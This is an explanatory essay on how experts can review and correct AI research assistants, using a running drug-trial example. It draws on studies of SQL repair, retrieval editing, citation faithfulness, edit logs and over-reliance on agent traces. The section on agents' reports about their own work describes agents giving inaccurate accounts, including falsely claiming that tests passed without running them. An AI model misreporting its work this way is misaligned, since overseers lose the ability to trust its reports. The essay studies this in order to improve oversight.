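The researchers also gave the same four tasks to the models with no human involved, ten times each. When given the requirements and the faulty query, GPT-5.4 repaired the query in 90–100% of runs, depending on the task. People working with the model got 23 queries right, which was 72% of the 32 they completed and 53% of the 43 they attempted.

This result weakens the case for having a person look for logical errors in a query when the requirements are already written down. Pasting the query and the requirements into the model and accepting its reply would probably have beaten the average participant. The result doesn't prove that the people made the model worse, because they had a time limit, many of them wanted to learn, and some never asked for a repair.

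A second model call can also do part of the checking. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) found that asking a model to verify whether a query matched its question predicted correctness better than agreement between repeated samples did. The same paper found that the number of joins hardly affected accuracy, which was 48% with no joins and 45% with three or more. Accuracy was 29% on questions that needed arithmetic, grouping, a subquery or conditional logic, compared with 51% on the rest. Checking row counts would miss many errors on such questions, such as a percentage with the wrong denominator.

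The models' scores on the debugging tasks show where a person may still be needed. The table gives the share of runs in which the model's query returned the same rows as the researchers' reference query. When writing a query from scratch, the model received the requirements and the schema but not the faulty query.

| Task | GPT-5.4 repairing | GPT-5.5 repairing | GPT-5.4 writing from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
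| Stations stocking the preferred product | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stations stocking only past purchases | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three months of growth | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Bonus points over consecutive months | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The faulty query for three months of growth probably helped GPT-5.4 because it contained information that the written requirements did not. The query was mostly right, so the model could infer from it how the researchers had interpreted the task. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to have lacked the ability to write such a query, since it could repair the faulty one every time.

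GPT-5.5's zero on the bonus points task probably has a similar cause. A customer's points build up over consecutive months, but the requirements don't specify what happens if a month is missing from the records. The researchers' brief review suggests that GPT-5.5 restarted the count after such a gap, while the reference query did not. The right choice depends on how the company runs its bonus scheme, not on SQL, and someone who works there could easily say which it is.

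Nobody in this experiment had that knowledge. The requirements were supposed to contain everything participants needed, and their task was to make the query match those requirements. The same is true of the other studies. Spider's tasks came with descriptions, and Ipeirotis and Zheng's came with hints. The participants were students or analysts working with unfamiliar databases. None of them had asked the question for their own purposes or knew anything about the data that the schema left out.

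These experiments therefore measure how well people check SQL against a specification. But the physician's main contribution to the drug A query was adding a condition on trial status to the specification. A current model would probably have written that condition correctly if anyone had mentioned it.

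## Reviewing and changing the retrieved evidence

The corrected query returns 350, but the assistant would still tell the physician that there was "no liver injury". That half of the answer comes from the document search, so repairing the SQL doesn't change it. The physician can check this part without knowing any technical language, because the passages are ordinary medical prose. But the most important passage is not among those the model received.

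### The search for drug A

These are the six passages that the search returned:

| Rank | Passage | What it reports | In the evidence set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1 report, abstract | Drug A was "well tolerated" | Yes |
| 2 | T1 report, conclusion | Nearly the same sentence | Yes |
| 3 | Textbook chapter | How drug A works | Yes |
| 4 | T2 press release | The trial met its main goal | Yes |
| 5 | T2 report, methods | How often patients had blood tests | No |
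| 6 | T3 report, results | Two cases of liver injury | No |

An interface can show the physician this whole table, including the two rows that the limit cut off. It can also show the search query, which often differs from what the user typed because many assistants have a model rewrite the question before searching. The new wording affects which passages rank highly. If the assistant searched for "drug A safety and tolerability", an abstract that says "well tolerated" would probably match better than a results paragraph about two patients' livers.

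A rewritten query can also contain a wrong guess. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafted its reasoning about a case, then used the draft to improve the search. For one sick child, the draft favoured parvovirus, so the system searched for parvovirus and found nothing on ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis. A paediatrician who saw the rewritten query could have broadened it.

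In the drug A search, the physician removes the T1 conclusion, which repeats the abstract, and the textbook chapter, which isn't about any of the trials, then adds the T3 passage from the bottom of the list. These changes are enough to correct "no liver injury" but don't establish that there were two cases in total, because neither "well tolerated" nor a press release gives the number of liver injuries in T1 and T2. So the physician opens both full reports and swaps in their tables of side effects, which list no liver injuries. The evidence set now has one passage for each completed trial and one free place.

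### Why omissions are harder to notice

A reviewer can spot a bad passage by reading it. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search that Kim and colleagues tested returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and one model used them in its answer. Anyone reviewing the evidence would have deleted them. But a reviewer can't tell from reading the retrieved passages what the search missed.

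People also tend to feel well informed by whatever they have read. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, had 1,261 people read about a school that was running out of water and might merge with another. Some read three arguments for merging and three against, while others read only one side. Those who read one side rated their information as just as adequate as those who read both sides did, and were slightly more confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100 versus 65). Compared with people who read both sides, those who read only the case for merging were 33 percentage points more likely to recommend it, and those who read only the case against were 32 points less likely.

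Retrieved evidence is often incomplete in medicine. Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts judge the top 16 passages for each of 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of a licensing exam. Only 21.8% of the passages contained a fact that a good answer needed, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. Together, the 16 passages covered 41% of the necessary facts.

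A less complete list of results can even look better, because more of the studies on it are relevant. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) reran the searches for four reviews with Elicit in early 2025. On average, 42% of the studies Elicit selected were eligible, compared with about 8% of the records from the traditional searches. But Elicit found only 39.5% of the eligible studies, while the traditional searches found 94.5%.

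By their count, Elicit left out 125 of the studies in the original reviews. It had retrieved 34 of these and then rejected them. The other 91 never appeared among its 500 candidates, although at least 76 of them were in the database it searches. Showing experts the rejected candidates could therefore have recovered at most about a quarter of the missing studies. Finding the rest would have required a different query or another way of searching the collection.

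An assistant that also has a database can use the query result as a checklist, which a pure document search can't do. The corrected SQL returns trials T1, T2 and T3, but the original evidence set has passages about only T1 and T2. If each document carries a trial identifier, software can display "3 trials, 2 with passages" without a language model. The physician would then know to look for the T3 report, even if it had ranked six-hundredth in the search.

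### Suggesting passages that the search missed

In *FootprintRAG*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) present a system for editing the evidence set before a model writes from it. They first interviewed eight researchers, from PhD candidates to early-career scientists, about how they search the literature. The researchers usually tried several versions of a query to see different sides of a topic, and AI tools that rewrote queries without showing them made it hard to tell what had been covered. Passages that matched the query's wording were often background or repetition, while a lower-ranked passage might contain a specific finding.

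The researchers knew that a cutoff can hide useful evidence, but they wanted to see only a short list of items below it that were worth a second look. They also wanted to confirm the evidence before synthesis, since citations attached to a finished summary don't show what the system left out.

FootprintRAG works as follows:

1. The system splits papers into passages. It also makes each figure searchable by combining its caption, the text that refers to it and a model's description.
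2. A model writes several versions of the question. Some search by meaning and others look for an exact term.
3. Each version retrieves a set of candidates, and a second ranking step keeps the best of them.
4. A model rates the support that each remaining passage offers as high, medium or low.
5. The user removes passages, restores discarded candidates or adds suggestions from the rest of the collection.
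6. The user confirms the evidence set, and a model writes the summary from it.

A grid shows every search, with a row for each strategy and a column for each round, so the user can see when strategies start finding the same things. In a demonstration with ten papers on data visualisation, two strategies converged on a single benchmark. The developers removed some passages about it and added others on unreliable outputs, and the new summary was no longer mainly about benchmarks.

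In the drug A search, the T3 report would appear in grey among the discarded candidates. The suggestions in step 5 come from elsewhere, from passages that the query did not retrieve at all. FootprintRAG ranks them by an Evidence Relation Score:

ERS = αA + βS + γQ

Each of the three terms runs from 0 to 1. A is the passage's average similarity to the passages the model rated high or medium. S is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of passages from the same paper already in the evidence set. Q is the passage's relevance to the query, which keeps the suggestions on topic. The user can adjust the weights α, β and γ.

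Suppose the collection also contains a letter to a medical journal about one of T3's two patients, and a third passage from the T1 report. The search retrieved neither. With the original four passages in the evidence set and equal weights, the scores are:

| Passage | A | S | Q | ERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter about T3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Third T1 passage | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

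The T1 passage is closer to both the query and what the search has already found. The letter ranks slightly higher only because it comes from a new source. If β fell below about 0.31, with the weights still adding up to 1, the T1 passage would rank higher.

The formula has some odd consequences. If the physician removes the duplicate T1 passage before looking at the suggestions, n falls from 2 to 1 and the third T1 passage rises to 0.73, ahead of the letter, so removing one redundant passage promotes another. S counts papers rather than trials, so a separate conference abstract about T1 with the same A and Q would score 0.90. Because A rewards similarity to passages that the model has already rated as useful, it could lower the score of a single alarming report among reassuring ones.

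The letter the physician adds describes a patient whom the T3 report already counts, so a model that adds up the cases in its passages could report three cases. That would be double counting, as with the repeated trials in the SQL.

Liu and colleagues tested FootprintRAG with ten graduate students and early-career researchers. Each had 35 minutes to use a collection of 16 papers to summarise how language models help to produce genome visualisations. On average, each participant made about 25 changes to the evidence, removing 10.6 passages, adding 12.9 of the suggestions and restoring 1.6 discarded candidates. When asked whether confirming the evidence had increased their trust in the summary, they gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 5.

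The study shows that people are willing to do this work and trust the result more, but it had no comparison group and did not score the summaries for accuracy, so it can't establish that the result was better. It is also unclear why participants restored so few of the discarded candidates, the group where the T3 report would be. The ranking may have discarded little of value, or participants may have paid more attention to the suggestions. They also worked with just 16 papers on closely related subjects, so they had far less to miss than a physician searching the medical literature.

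### What developers and frequent users wanted to control

Engineers who build RAG systems have better controls than most experts do. *RAG Without the Lag* (Romero Lauro, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGGY, a debugging tool whose retrieval panel lists every passage in the collection in order of relevance. The user can search the list and select or deselect any passage, overriding the ranking. A histogram of all the passages' scores helps the user see when a search barely distinguishes between them. The user can also edit the query, then rerun either the search alone or the search and every later step.

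A more technical setting is passage length. A system normally cuts documents into passages of a fixed length before indexing them, and a cut in the wrong place could separate the words "two cases" from the heading "Liver injury". Changing the length means indexing the collection again, which can take hours. RAGGY prepares hundreds of indexes in advance, so the engineer sees the effect of a change in under a second.

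Twelve engineers used RAGGY to improve an assistant that answered questions from 220 hospital documents. Eleven checked the retrieved passages before they examined the other steps. This fits Ought's finding that most of Elicit's failures began in the search. On average, 71.3% of an engineer's changes to the search settings would have required re-indexing in an ordinary tool.

The engineers also wanted to know where a passage came from. "I just want to see the document in full," one said. The physician needed the full document to find the side-effect tables for T1 and T2. Another participant, a data scientist, imagined non-technical colleagues scrolling through the list of passages and pointing out the right ones, which is close to what a domain expert would do. But the engineers had the correct answers and links to the source documents, and the study did not measure whether their changes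 improved the assistant's accuracy.

Commercial research tools offer much less control. *InterDeepResearch* interviewed eight frequent users of such tools and watched them work. One user could see that OpenAI's Deep Research was searching or reading, but not what it was searching for or what it had read. Another sometimes noticed the research going off course and could "only watch helplessly as it continues down that path". Users could object only after the report was finished, and then had to wait through another long run.

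InterDeepResearch lets users interrupt the agent, give it new instructions and quote retrieved material back to it. In a study without a comparison group, 15 users rated its support for steering the research at 4.4 out of 5, but one asked for a way to delete earlier material and another for a way to edit it. Deleting a passage from the evidence set keeps it out of the model's input, which telling the model to ignore the passage may not do.

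### Whether changing the passages improves the answer

None of these user studies measured whether editing the evidence made the answers more accurate. *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee, 2026), the most careful related test, used an automatic filter instead of a human editor on 18 topics from a public evaluation of RAG systems. The filter removed on-topic passages that GPT-4.1 judged did little to answer the question and replaced them with lower-ranked passages that did more, up to a total of 20.

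Any change to the passages can alter an answer, so as a control, the researchers also removed the same number of passages at random, matched as closely as possible for relevance, rank and length. They repeated this 20 times for each topic and averaged the results.

Two human annotators, who did not know what the filter had decided, found useful evidence more often in passages it kept than in passages it removed. Of 15 passages that the filter kept and a random control removed, both annotators found useful evidence in 14. Of 15 that the filter removed and the control kept, one annotator found useful evidence in 11 and the other in 12.

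Whether the answers improved depended on the grader. In a Qwen model's grades, the filter added 2.9 percentage points to the share of essential points that the answers fully covered, with gains on 13 of the 18 topics. In Claude Sonnet 5's grades of the same answers, that share barely changed (−0.03 points). The two sets of grades showed the same direction of effect on only 8 topics.

This result is a reason not to assume that better passages mean better answers, but the physician's edits could still be useful. Most of the passages the filter removed were also useful, so the two evidence sets differed only modestly in quality. With 20 passages, the same fact may also appear more than once, whereas the physician is adding the only passage that reports any liver injury. Ought's experiment is a closer comparison, in which Elicit became much more accurate on one task after its developers supplied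 the right paragraphs by hand.

The amount of text the model receives also matters. In *CURATOR*, Dasgupta, Parikh and Gangadharaiah (2026) trained a model to select the most useful sentences from retrieved passages. On questions that require several facts, their method produced 48.7% correct answers when the text was limited to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), compared with 40.3% for the best alternative. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the figures were 56.8% and 56.6%.

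A much easier fix for drug A would be to give the model all six passages. Current models can read far more than that, and the T3 report would have been included without anyone having to notice that it was missing. A higher limit is probably sensible, but it wouldn't add a passage that the search never retrieved, such as the letter.

Extra passages can also make answers worse. In Kim and colleagues' tests on published clinical cases, ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5 percentage points. With a small Llama model, when the search missed the evidence for a necessary fact, the answer included that fact 39% of the time, compared with 47% when the model answered without any passages. The model apparently left out facts it would otherwise have included, so an incomplete set of evidence can be worse than none.

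Kim and colleagues then improved the search by rewriting the queries and adding a filter trained on the medical experts' judgements. The improved search beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models they tested, by 0.4 to 4.5 points on medical exam questions. The two strongest models still did no better with it than without retrieval. But those questions mostly concerned established medicine, which strong models have already learned in training. A model can't have learned the results of a trial that was absent from its training data, so a question like the one about drug A depends much more on the search.

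### Keeping only the evidence one agrees with

An expert who can remove passages can also remove inconvenient ones. For example, if the physician has prescribed drug A for years, they might delete the T3 report on the grounds that a trial of 50 people is too small to mean much. That reason is respectable, and the physician may sincerely believe it, but the assistant would again report no liver injury, and its answer would now have an expert's approval.

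Summarising a review by Raymond Nickerson, *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes this tendency, known as confirmation bias, as largely unintentional and notes that it affects how people search for, interpret and remember evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) adds that people testing a belief look for what they would expect to see if it were true and rarely try to prove it false. A physician who believes that drug A is safe might check that the passages on T1 are sound without ever asking what evidence is missing.

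There seems to be no experiment on whether experts selectively delete passages from an AI assistant's evidence set, so the size of the problem is unknown. FootprintRAG's participants said they removed background, repetition and weakly related material, but this is their own account, and their topic, genome visualisation, is one that few people have strong feelings about. Selective removal would probably matter if it happened, because one-sided evidence strongly changed what people recommended in Gehlbach and colleagues' experiment.

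The objection is serious, but it isn't a reason to hide the evidence set. A physician who can't edit the passages can still reject an unwelcome answer or rephrase the question until the assistant gives a more welcome one. Neither leaves a clear record of what the physician ignored, but an editable evidence set can.

One safeguard is for the physician to write down what counts as evidence before seeing the passages. For drug A, the rule could be "results on side effects from any completed trial". This would exclude the textbook chapter and the press release but keep the T3 report, however small the trial was. To exclude trials with fewer than 100 people, the physician would have to write that into the rule, and a colleague could then ask why.

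Elicit already has much of this. Users can edit its inclusion criteria and override its decisions, and a spreadsheet shows whether each paper meets each criterion. This kind of record makes errors visible. Lau and Golder found a study that met every criterion but was still excluded, because it scored 4.8 and the threshold required a score above 4.8.

The interface should also log every removal with a reason and keep the removed passage easy to open. In Gehlbach and colleagues' experiment, people who read one side of the argument and then the other recommended merging about as often as those who had seen everything from the start. Someone who reads the physician's answer could likewise reconsider it after opening the T3 report.

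Telling the reviewer to look for opposing evidence may not be enough. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested this instruction on AI agents that received a hypothesis before they searched. It raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for a Qwen model and 30 for a GLM model. A MiniMax model opened more of the opposing evidence, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. People may respond differently, but these mixed results are a reason to test such prompts before relying on them.

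Systematic reviews, which try to collect all the research on a question, commonly use a second reviewer. In *Prompt design in large language model health coaching chatbots*, a similar kind of review, pairs of reviewers independently applied preset criteria and settled disagreements by discussion. This example doesn't establish that the procedure reduces bias, and following it for every question a physician asks would be a lot of work.

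An assistant could reduce the second reviewer's work by sending only the removals that depend on judgement, such as deleting a passage because the study is "too small" or "unreliable". Duplicates can be left out because deleting one loses nothing, and software can check that the other copy is still there. For drug A, the T3 report would be the only removal to send. The second reviewer should read the report before seeing the physician's reason for removing it, since a colleague from the same clinic may find that reason just as convincing.

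## Producing the answer from approved inputs and keeping the corrections

The physician has corrected the query and added the T3 passage to the evidence set, but the screen still shows the answer the assistant wrote from the earlier inputs, "1,150 people, no liver injury". Until the assistant writes a new answer, the interface should mark the old one as out of date so that nobody copies it into a report.

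### What has to run again

Each artefact depends on earlier ones. The total depends on the query and the data, and the query depends on what the physician and the assistant agreed the question means. If the system records these links, it can rerun every step that depends, directly or indirectly, on an item the expert changed, much as a spreadsheet recalculates when someone changes a cell.

| The physician's edit | Steps to rerun | Effect | Unaffected |
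|---|---|---|---|
| Count only completed trials | Query, list of trials, answer | 1,150 becomes 850 | Document search |
| Count each trial once | Query, list of trials, answer | 850 becomes 350 | Document search |
| Restore the T3 passage | Answer | "No liver injury" becomes two cases | Query and total |

If a rerun step gives the same result, nothing that depends only on that step has to change. Counting each trial once still returns T1, T2 and T3, so the physician doesn't have to recheck that every trial has a passage.

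Rerunning too much is also a problem, because it can discard the expert's later edits. If the physician rewords the document search after choosing passages, the system should reapply those choices to the new results and ask only about passages the physician hasn't seen. Each approval should cover only one version of an item. If the query returns a fourth trial next month because T4 has finished, the physician needs to approve the rows again.

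The synthesis step should then receive the question, the agreed clause about completed trials, the approved rows and the approved passages. It should not receive the old answer or the passages the physician removed. A model given "1,150" again may repeat it, as Lee and colleagues' system sometimes repeated earlier mistakes. The new answer could be: "Completed trials of drug A with a European site enrolled 350 people. T3 recorded two cases of liver injury, and T1 and T2 recorded none."

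### Pausing and editing in ResearStudio

*ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) describes an open-source research agent that the user can pause at any moment. One model writes a plan as an editable to-do file, and another carries it out with tools for searching, reading documents and running code. A web page shows each action and file as it appears. Pausing stops all further calls to the language models. The user can then change the plan, a script or a data file, reject a search result, or correct the text the system extracted from a document, and resume. The user can also go back to an earlier snapshot.

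When the user edits a file, ResearStudio saves it and notifies the agent. The paper doesn't describe any record of which results depend on which files, so the agent or the user apparently has to work out what to redo.

Yang and Weng evaluated the system on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps and tools to answer. Its average score is 69.70% in their results table, level with the best competitor, but 70.91% in their text. Both figures are above the 67.36% they list for OpenAI's DeepResearch. No human intervened in any of these runs, so they show that an agent users can pause can perform well without being paused. Yang and Weng acknowledge that they have not measured the benefit of human intervention.

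### How approved inputs can still produce a wrong answer

An expert can approve every input and still get a wrong sentence, because the model may misread what it was given. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often responses cited a wrong value from a table or left out a relevant one. On a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia tables, 14.0% of responses from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, contained such an error. Telling the model not to miscite or omit anything lowered this only to 12.5%. The best model tested, gpt-oss-20b, made these errors in 5.7% of responses. Larger models probably do better, and few would misread a table of three trials, but a query can return hundreds of rows.

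Software can avoid some of this by inserting the total into the sentence and having the model write only the words around it. Those words can still be wrong. For example, "350 people took drug A" contains the right number, but if the trials had placebo groups, fewer than 350 people took the drug.

A model may also fill a gap from its training. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 39 open-weight models the same questions with two versions of a text, one containing the necessary information and one without it. Most models wrongly answered without the information more often than they wrongly declined with it. Gemma 4 31B answered 23% of the time without the information and declined 7% of the time with it. Qwen3.6 27B answered without the information 28% of the time, and 57% of the time with its reasoning mode on. The original answer, "no liver injury",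 was also given without enough information.

More recent models also make mistakes when they have only the right documents. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested agents from six leading labs, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on 41 questions about an invented financial archive. When the folder contained only the documents needed for the answer, which is roughly what a perfect reviewer would approve, the agents were wrong in 11–17% of attempts. They were always right on questions that took two linked look-ups, but accuracy on those that took five ranged from 55% to 86%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were few questions and Sánchez found that some conclusions depended on how the grading program matched answers.

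Adding the rest of the archive to the folder lowered accuracy by another 4 to 18 percentage points, partly because the agents then had to find the right documents. This is some evidence for limiting the synthesis step to approved inputs.

Citations don't solve the problem either. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the citations in web research reports by 14 models. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39–77% of cases. The method may exaggerate the problem, because it applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been intended to support. Still, a physician who clicks a link and finds a page about drug A has learned little about whether the cited sentence is true.

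Support also fell as the models searched more. With a limit of two tool calls, the sources supported 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's claims and 79% of GPT-5.4's. With a limit of 150, the figures were 58% and 17%. Models may therefore report a small set of evidence more accurately, but cutting the passages too short can leave more claims unsupported. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), sources supported 45% of a small model's cited claims, which rose to 58% when the model was given more of each source.

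### Why the published error rates differ so much

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, had models answer requests using only a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 74.2% of the time, compared with 69.6% for GPT-5 and 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These models are about a year old or more. By contrast, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports average faithfulness above 0.96 for every version of a system running GPT-5.1.

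Much of the gap could come from how answers are scored. In the FACTS test, a single unsupported claim fails the whole response, while the 0.96 is an average of scores that give partial credit. If an answer makes ten independent claims and each has a 97% chance of being supported, all ten are supported only 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74). A physician who acts on the whole answer needs to know how often every claim is supported. The system also ran on the same model that graded it, GPT-5.1, which may have made the grades generous.

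Some faithfulness scores can be high for answers that aren't useful. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports scores of 0.89 to 0.90 with retrieved passages and 0.978 with none, because the score only counted contradictions and there were no passages to contradict. A model can also score perfectly by refusing to answer, as one did in *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) when instructed not to make things up. A useful test must therefore also check whether the answer includes what the evidence contains, such as the two cases in T3.

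### Checking each sentence against the evidence

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a check that compares each sentence with the inputs its writer received. A language model carries out the steps:

1. Copy out every piece of the input that supports the sentence. If these pieces don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. Set aside any piece that has no source. If the rest no longer supports the sentence, the writer relied on unsourced material.
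3. Look at the sentence's own citations. If it has none, or if the cited sources don't cover the whole sentence, the citation is at fault.

Applied by hand to some possible sentences about drug A, the check gives these results:

| Draft sentence | Source cited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trials with a European site enrolled 350 people. | Query result | Supported |
| T1 and T2 recorded no liver injuries. | T1 report | True to the evidence, but the T2 report is not cited |
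| Liver injury is common with drugs of this type. | T3 report | Hallucination, even if it happens to be true |
| Drug A caused two liver injuries. | T3 report | Hallucination, because the passage records two cases but not their cause |

An automatic checker could easily pass the last sentence. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that its checker sometimes treats a cautious finding and a more confident restatement as equivalent. The checker can also flag sound answers when the passages repeat or contradict each other. It compares the answer only with the evidence supplied, so it can't detect a mistake in that evidence. Such a checker would have accepted 1,150 as long as the query returned it.

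Hirsch and colleagues' method matched human annotators' verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences. Cheng and colleagues compared the two models that grade the FACTS test with human ratings of 320 responses. The published figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 33 of the 68 unsupported responses and GPT-5 flagged 46. Gemini also wrongly flagged 17% of the supported responses, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged 27%. With error rates like these, a checker is better used to highlight sentences for the expert than to rewrite them automatically.

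Hirsch and colleagues tested three research systems in which several agents search, take notes and write, and they also traced where the errors began. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the agent that assembled the report, and most were faulty citations. When the researchers replaced the notes this agent received with the original snippets, the share of its citations that supported their claims rose from 88% to 94%. The share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, though the margins of error are nearly as large as that gain. The physician's assistant should therefore pass on the T3 passage itself rather than a model's summary of it.

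### What agents report about their own work

After rerunning several steps, an assistant will probably describe what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with automatic logs from 5,851 sessions with developers. A typical session contained 59 actions, and its final report made four claims. On average, the reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions.

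Summaries normally leave things out, since a report of every action would be as long as the log. The bigger problem is that readers could hardly use the amount left out to spot trouble. Reports omitted only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code than in other sessions.

The researchers also compared each report with the plan the agent stated before starting. When the agent followed its plan, the report matched the log. The further the agent departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan rather than the agent's actions (a correlation of 0.55). The measure is coarse because it compares types of action, such as reading or writing, and most reports contain few claims. But the pattern is worrying for anyone who reads only the report.

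In one example, an agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log showed it had searched the test files and never run them. It is unclear how common such false claims are. The model that judged whether the log supported each claim agreed poorly with hand coding, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusions from its figures.

All the sessions involved coding, so research assistants may behave differently, but the same thing could happen with drug A. An assistant might plan to read the reports of all completed trials, find passages from only T1 and T2, and then state that it reviewed all completed trials. If the interface shows "3 trials, 2 with passages" beside that statement, the physician can see that it is false. Likewise, after an edit, showing the old and new queries side by side, with their totals of 850 and 350 underneath, is more useful than saying "I've updated the total."

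Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest treating claims about outcomes differently from claims about actions. An interface can link a claim about an action, such as "I searched the T3 report", to the search. It should link a claim about an outcome, such as "No other liver injuries were found", to the step that checked for them, and mark the claim if there is no such step.

### Turning a correction into a shared rule

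So far, the physician has repaired one answer. If a colleague asks about drug B tomorrow, the assistant may again count each trial once per site. *GenEdit* (Maamari, Landy and Mhedhbi, 2025) describes a text-to-SQL system for businesses that keeps such corrections. Its model works from a shared collection of instructions, example query fragments and database descriptions, drawn from the company's documents and past queries.

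In one GenEdit example, an analyst at a holding company asks about "our" sports organisations, and the query returns every organisation in the database. The analyst points this out in ordinary language. GenEdit then identifies which instructions and examples the complaint concerns, plans a change and drafts it, in this case revising two examples and one instruction. The analyst can edit the drafts and stage them, which means testing them in a copy of the system, where GenEdit writes the query again. The analyst can repeat the process until the query is right.

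After the analyst submits the changes, the system runs a regression test, which checks that it still correctly answers a set of questions with known answers. A person must then approve the changes before they apply to everyone. GenEdit logs every change, so the company can audit the changes or return to an earlier version.

Shared instructions appear to improve accuracy. On a sample of BIRD questions, GenEdit scored 60.6% with GPT-4o, and removing the instructions lowered its score to 50.0%, the largest drop from removing any component. But this doesn't show that experts' corrections improve the instructions. Maamari and colleagues say they track how many suggested edits users accept, with or without changes, but they give no figures for either.

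Reuse multiplies mistakes as well as repairs. Suppose a new rule has probability q of being right. If it is right, it repairs a share r of the later answers it applies to, and if it is wrong, it spoils a share s of them. Adding the rule improves accuracy on average only if

qr > (1 − q)s

The number of later questions cancels out of the condition, but it does determine how much damage a bad rule can do before someone notices. In an invented example, a rule is 95% likely to be right, repairs 10% of answers if right and spoils 80% if wrong. It is worth adding because the expected share of answers repaired (0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095) exceeds the expected share spoiled (0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04). If a better model would have made the mistake in only 3% of answers, the same rule does more harm than good on average (0.0285 against 0.04). As models improve, rules have fewer mistakes to repair, but a wrong rule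 can still spoil most of the answers it affects.

The physician's corrections differ in how safe they are to share. "A trial has one row per site after this join, so count it once" is a fact about the database and would help almost everyone. "Count only completed trials" was right for this question but would be wrong for someone planning recruitment. Sharing "Ignore trials with fewer than 100 people" would remove T3 and both its liver injuries from every later answer about drug A. A sensible default is to apply a correction only to the current answer and make sharing it a separate decision, with approval from a second expert in the subject.

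A regression test would catch the rule about small trials only if one of its questions depended on a small trial. Adding each corrected question to the test set helps if the test also keeps a copy of the data. After every rule change, the test would then check that the drug A question still returns three trials and 350 people.

### What to record about each edit

Software should write the edit log as the changes happen, because a model's own account would probably leave most of them out. For the repair to the join, the log could look like this:

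| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who made the change and when | The physician, with the date and time |
| The item before and after | Both versions of the query |
| The reason | "T2 is in here three times, count it once" |
| The evidence for it | Six rows but only three trials |
| What reran and what changed | Total from 850 to 350, list of trials unchanged, answer rewritten |
| How far the change applies | This answer only |
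| Who approved it | The physician, plus a second expert if it becomes a shared rule |
| The versions in use | Model, instructions, database schema, document collection and data |
| Any later reversal | Who undid the change and why |

The data version is easy to leave out of the record. If T4 finishes with 140 participants, the same query will correctly return 490, and without a recorded version, the earlier 350 would look like a mistake.

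Reversals are worth recording for another reason. They give a minimum estimate of how often reviewers spoil something that was right.

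## When seeing the steps makes people too confident

The physician can now open the query, the rows behind the 350, the passages and a log of every edit. This access makes mistakes easier to catch, but it also makes an answer look checked when nobody has checked it. Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's right outputs and rejecting its wrong ones, and over-reliance means accepting wrong ones.

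Suppose the assistant had listed its steps beside the original answer, "1,150 people, no liver injury". The steps would be finding the trials of drug A, matching them to European sites, adding up the participants and searching the reports for liver injury. A careful researcher would do much the same, so the list would give the physician little reason to look further, even though the assistant made mistakes in carrying out the steps.

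### Sensible steps, wrong answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an AI agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were already familiar with such agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and keeps a trace of its plan and actions, with screenshots of the pages it visited.

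In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan or take over the browser. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts gave a wrong result. The worst results were on a task to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, which failed in 10 of 12 attempts. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

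Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust the agent anyway.

The second study tested three shorter ways of presenting a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A "citation" version justified the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. With each format, each participant judged three answers, two of which were wrong.

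| Format | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
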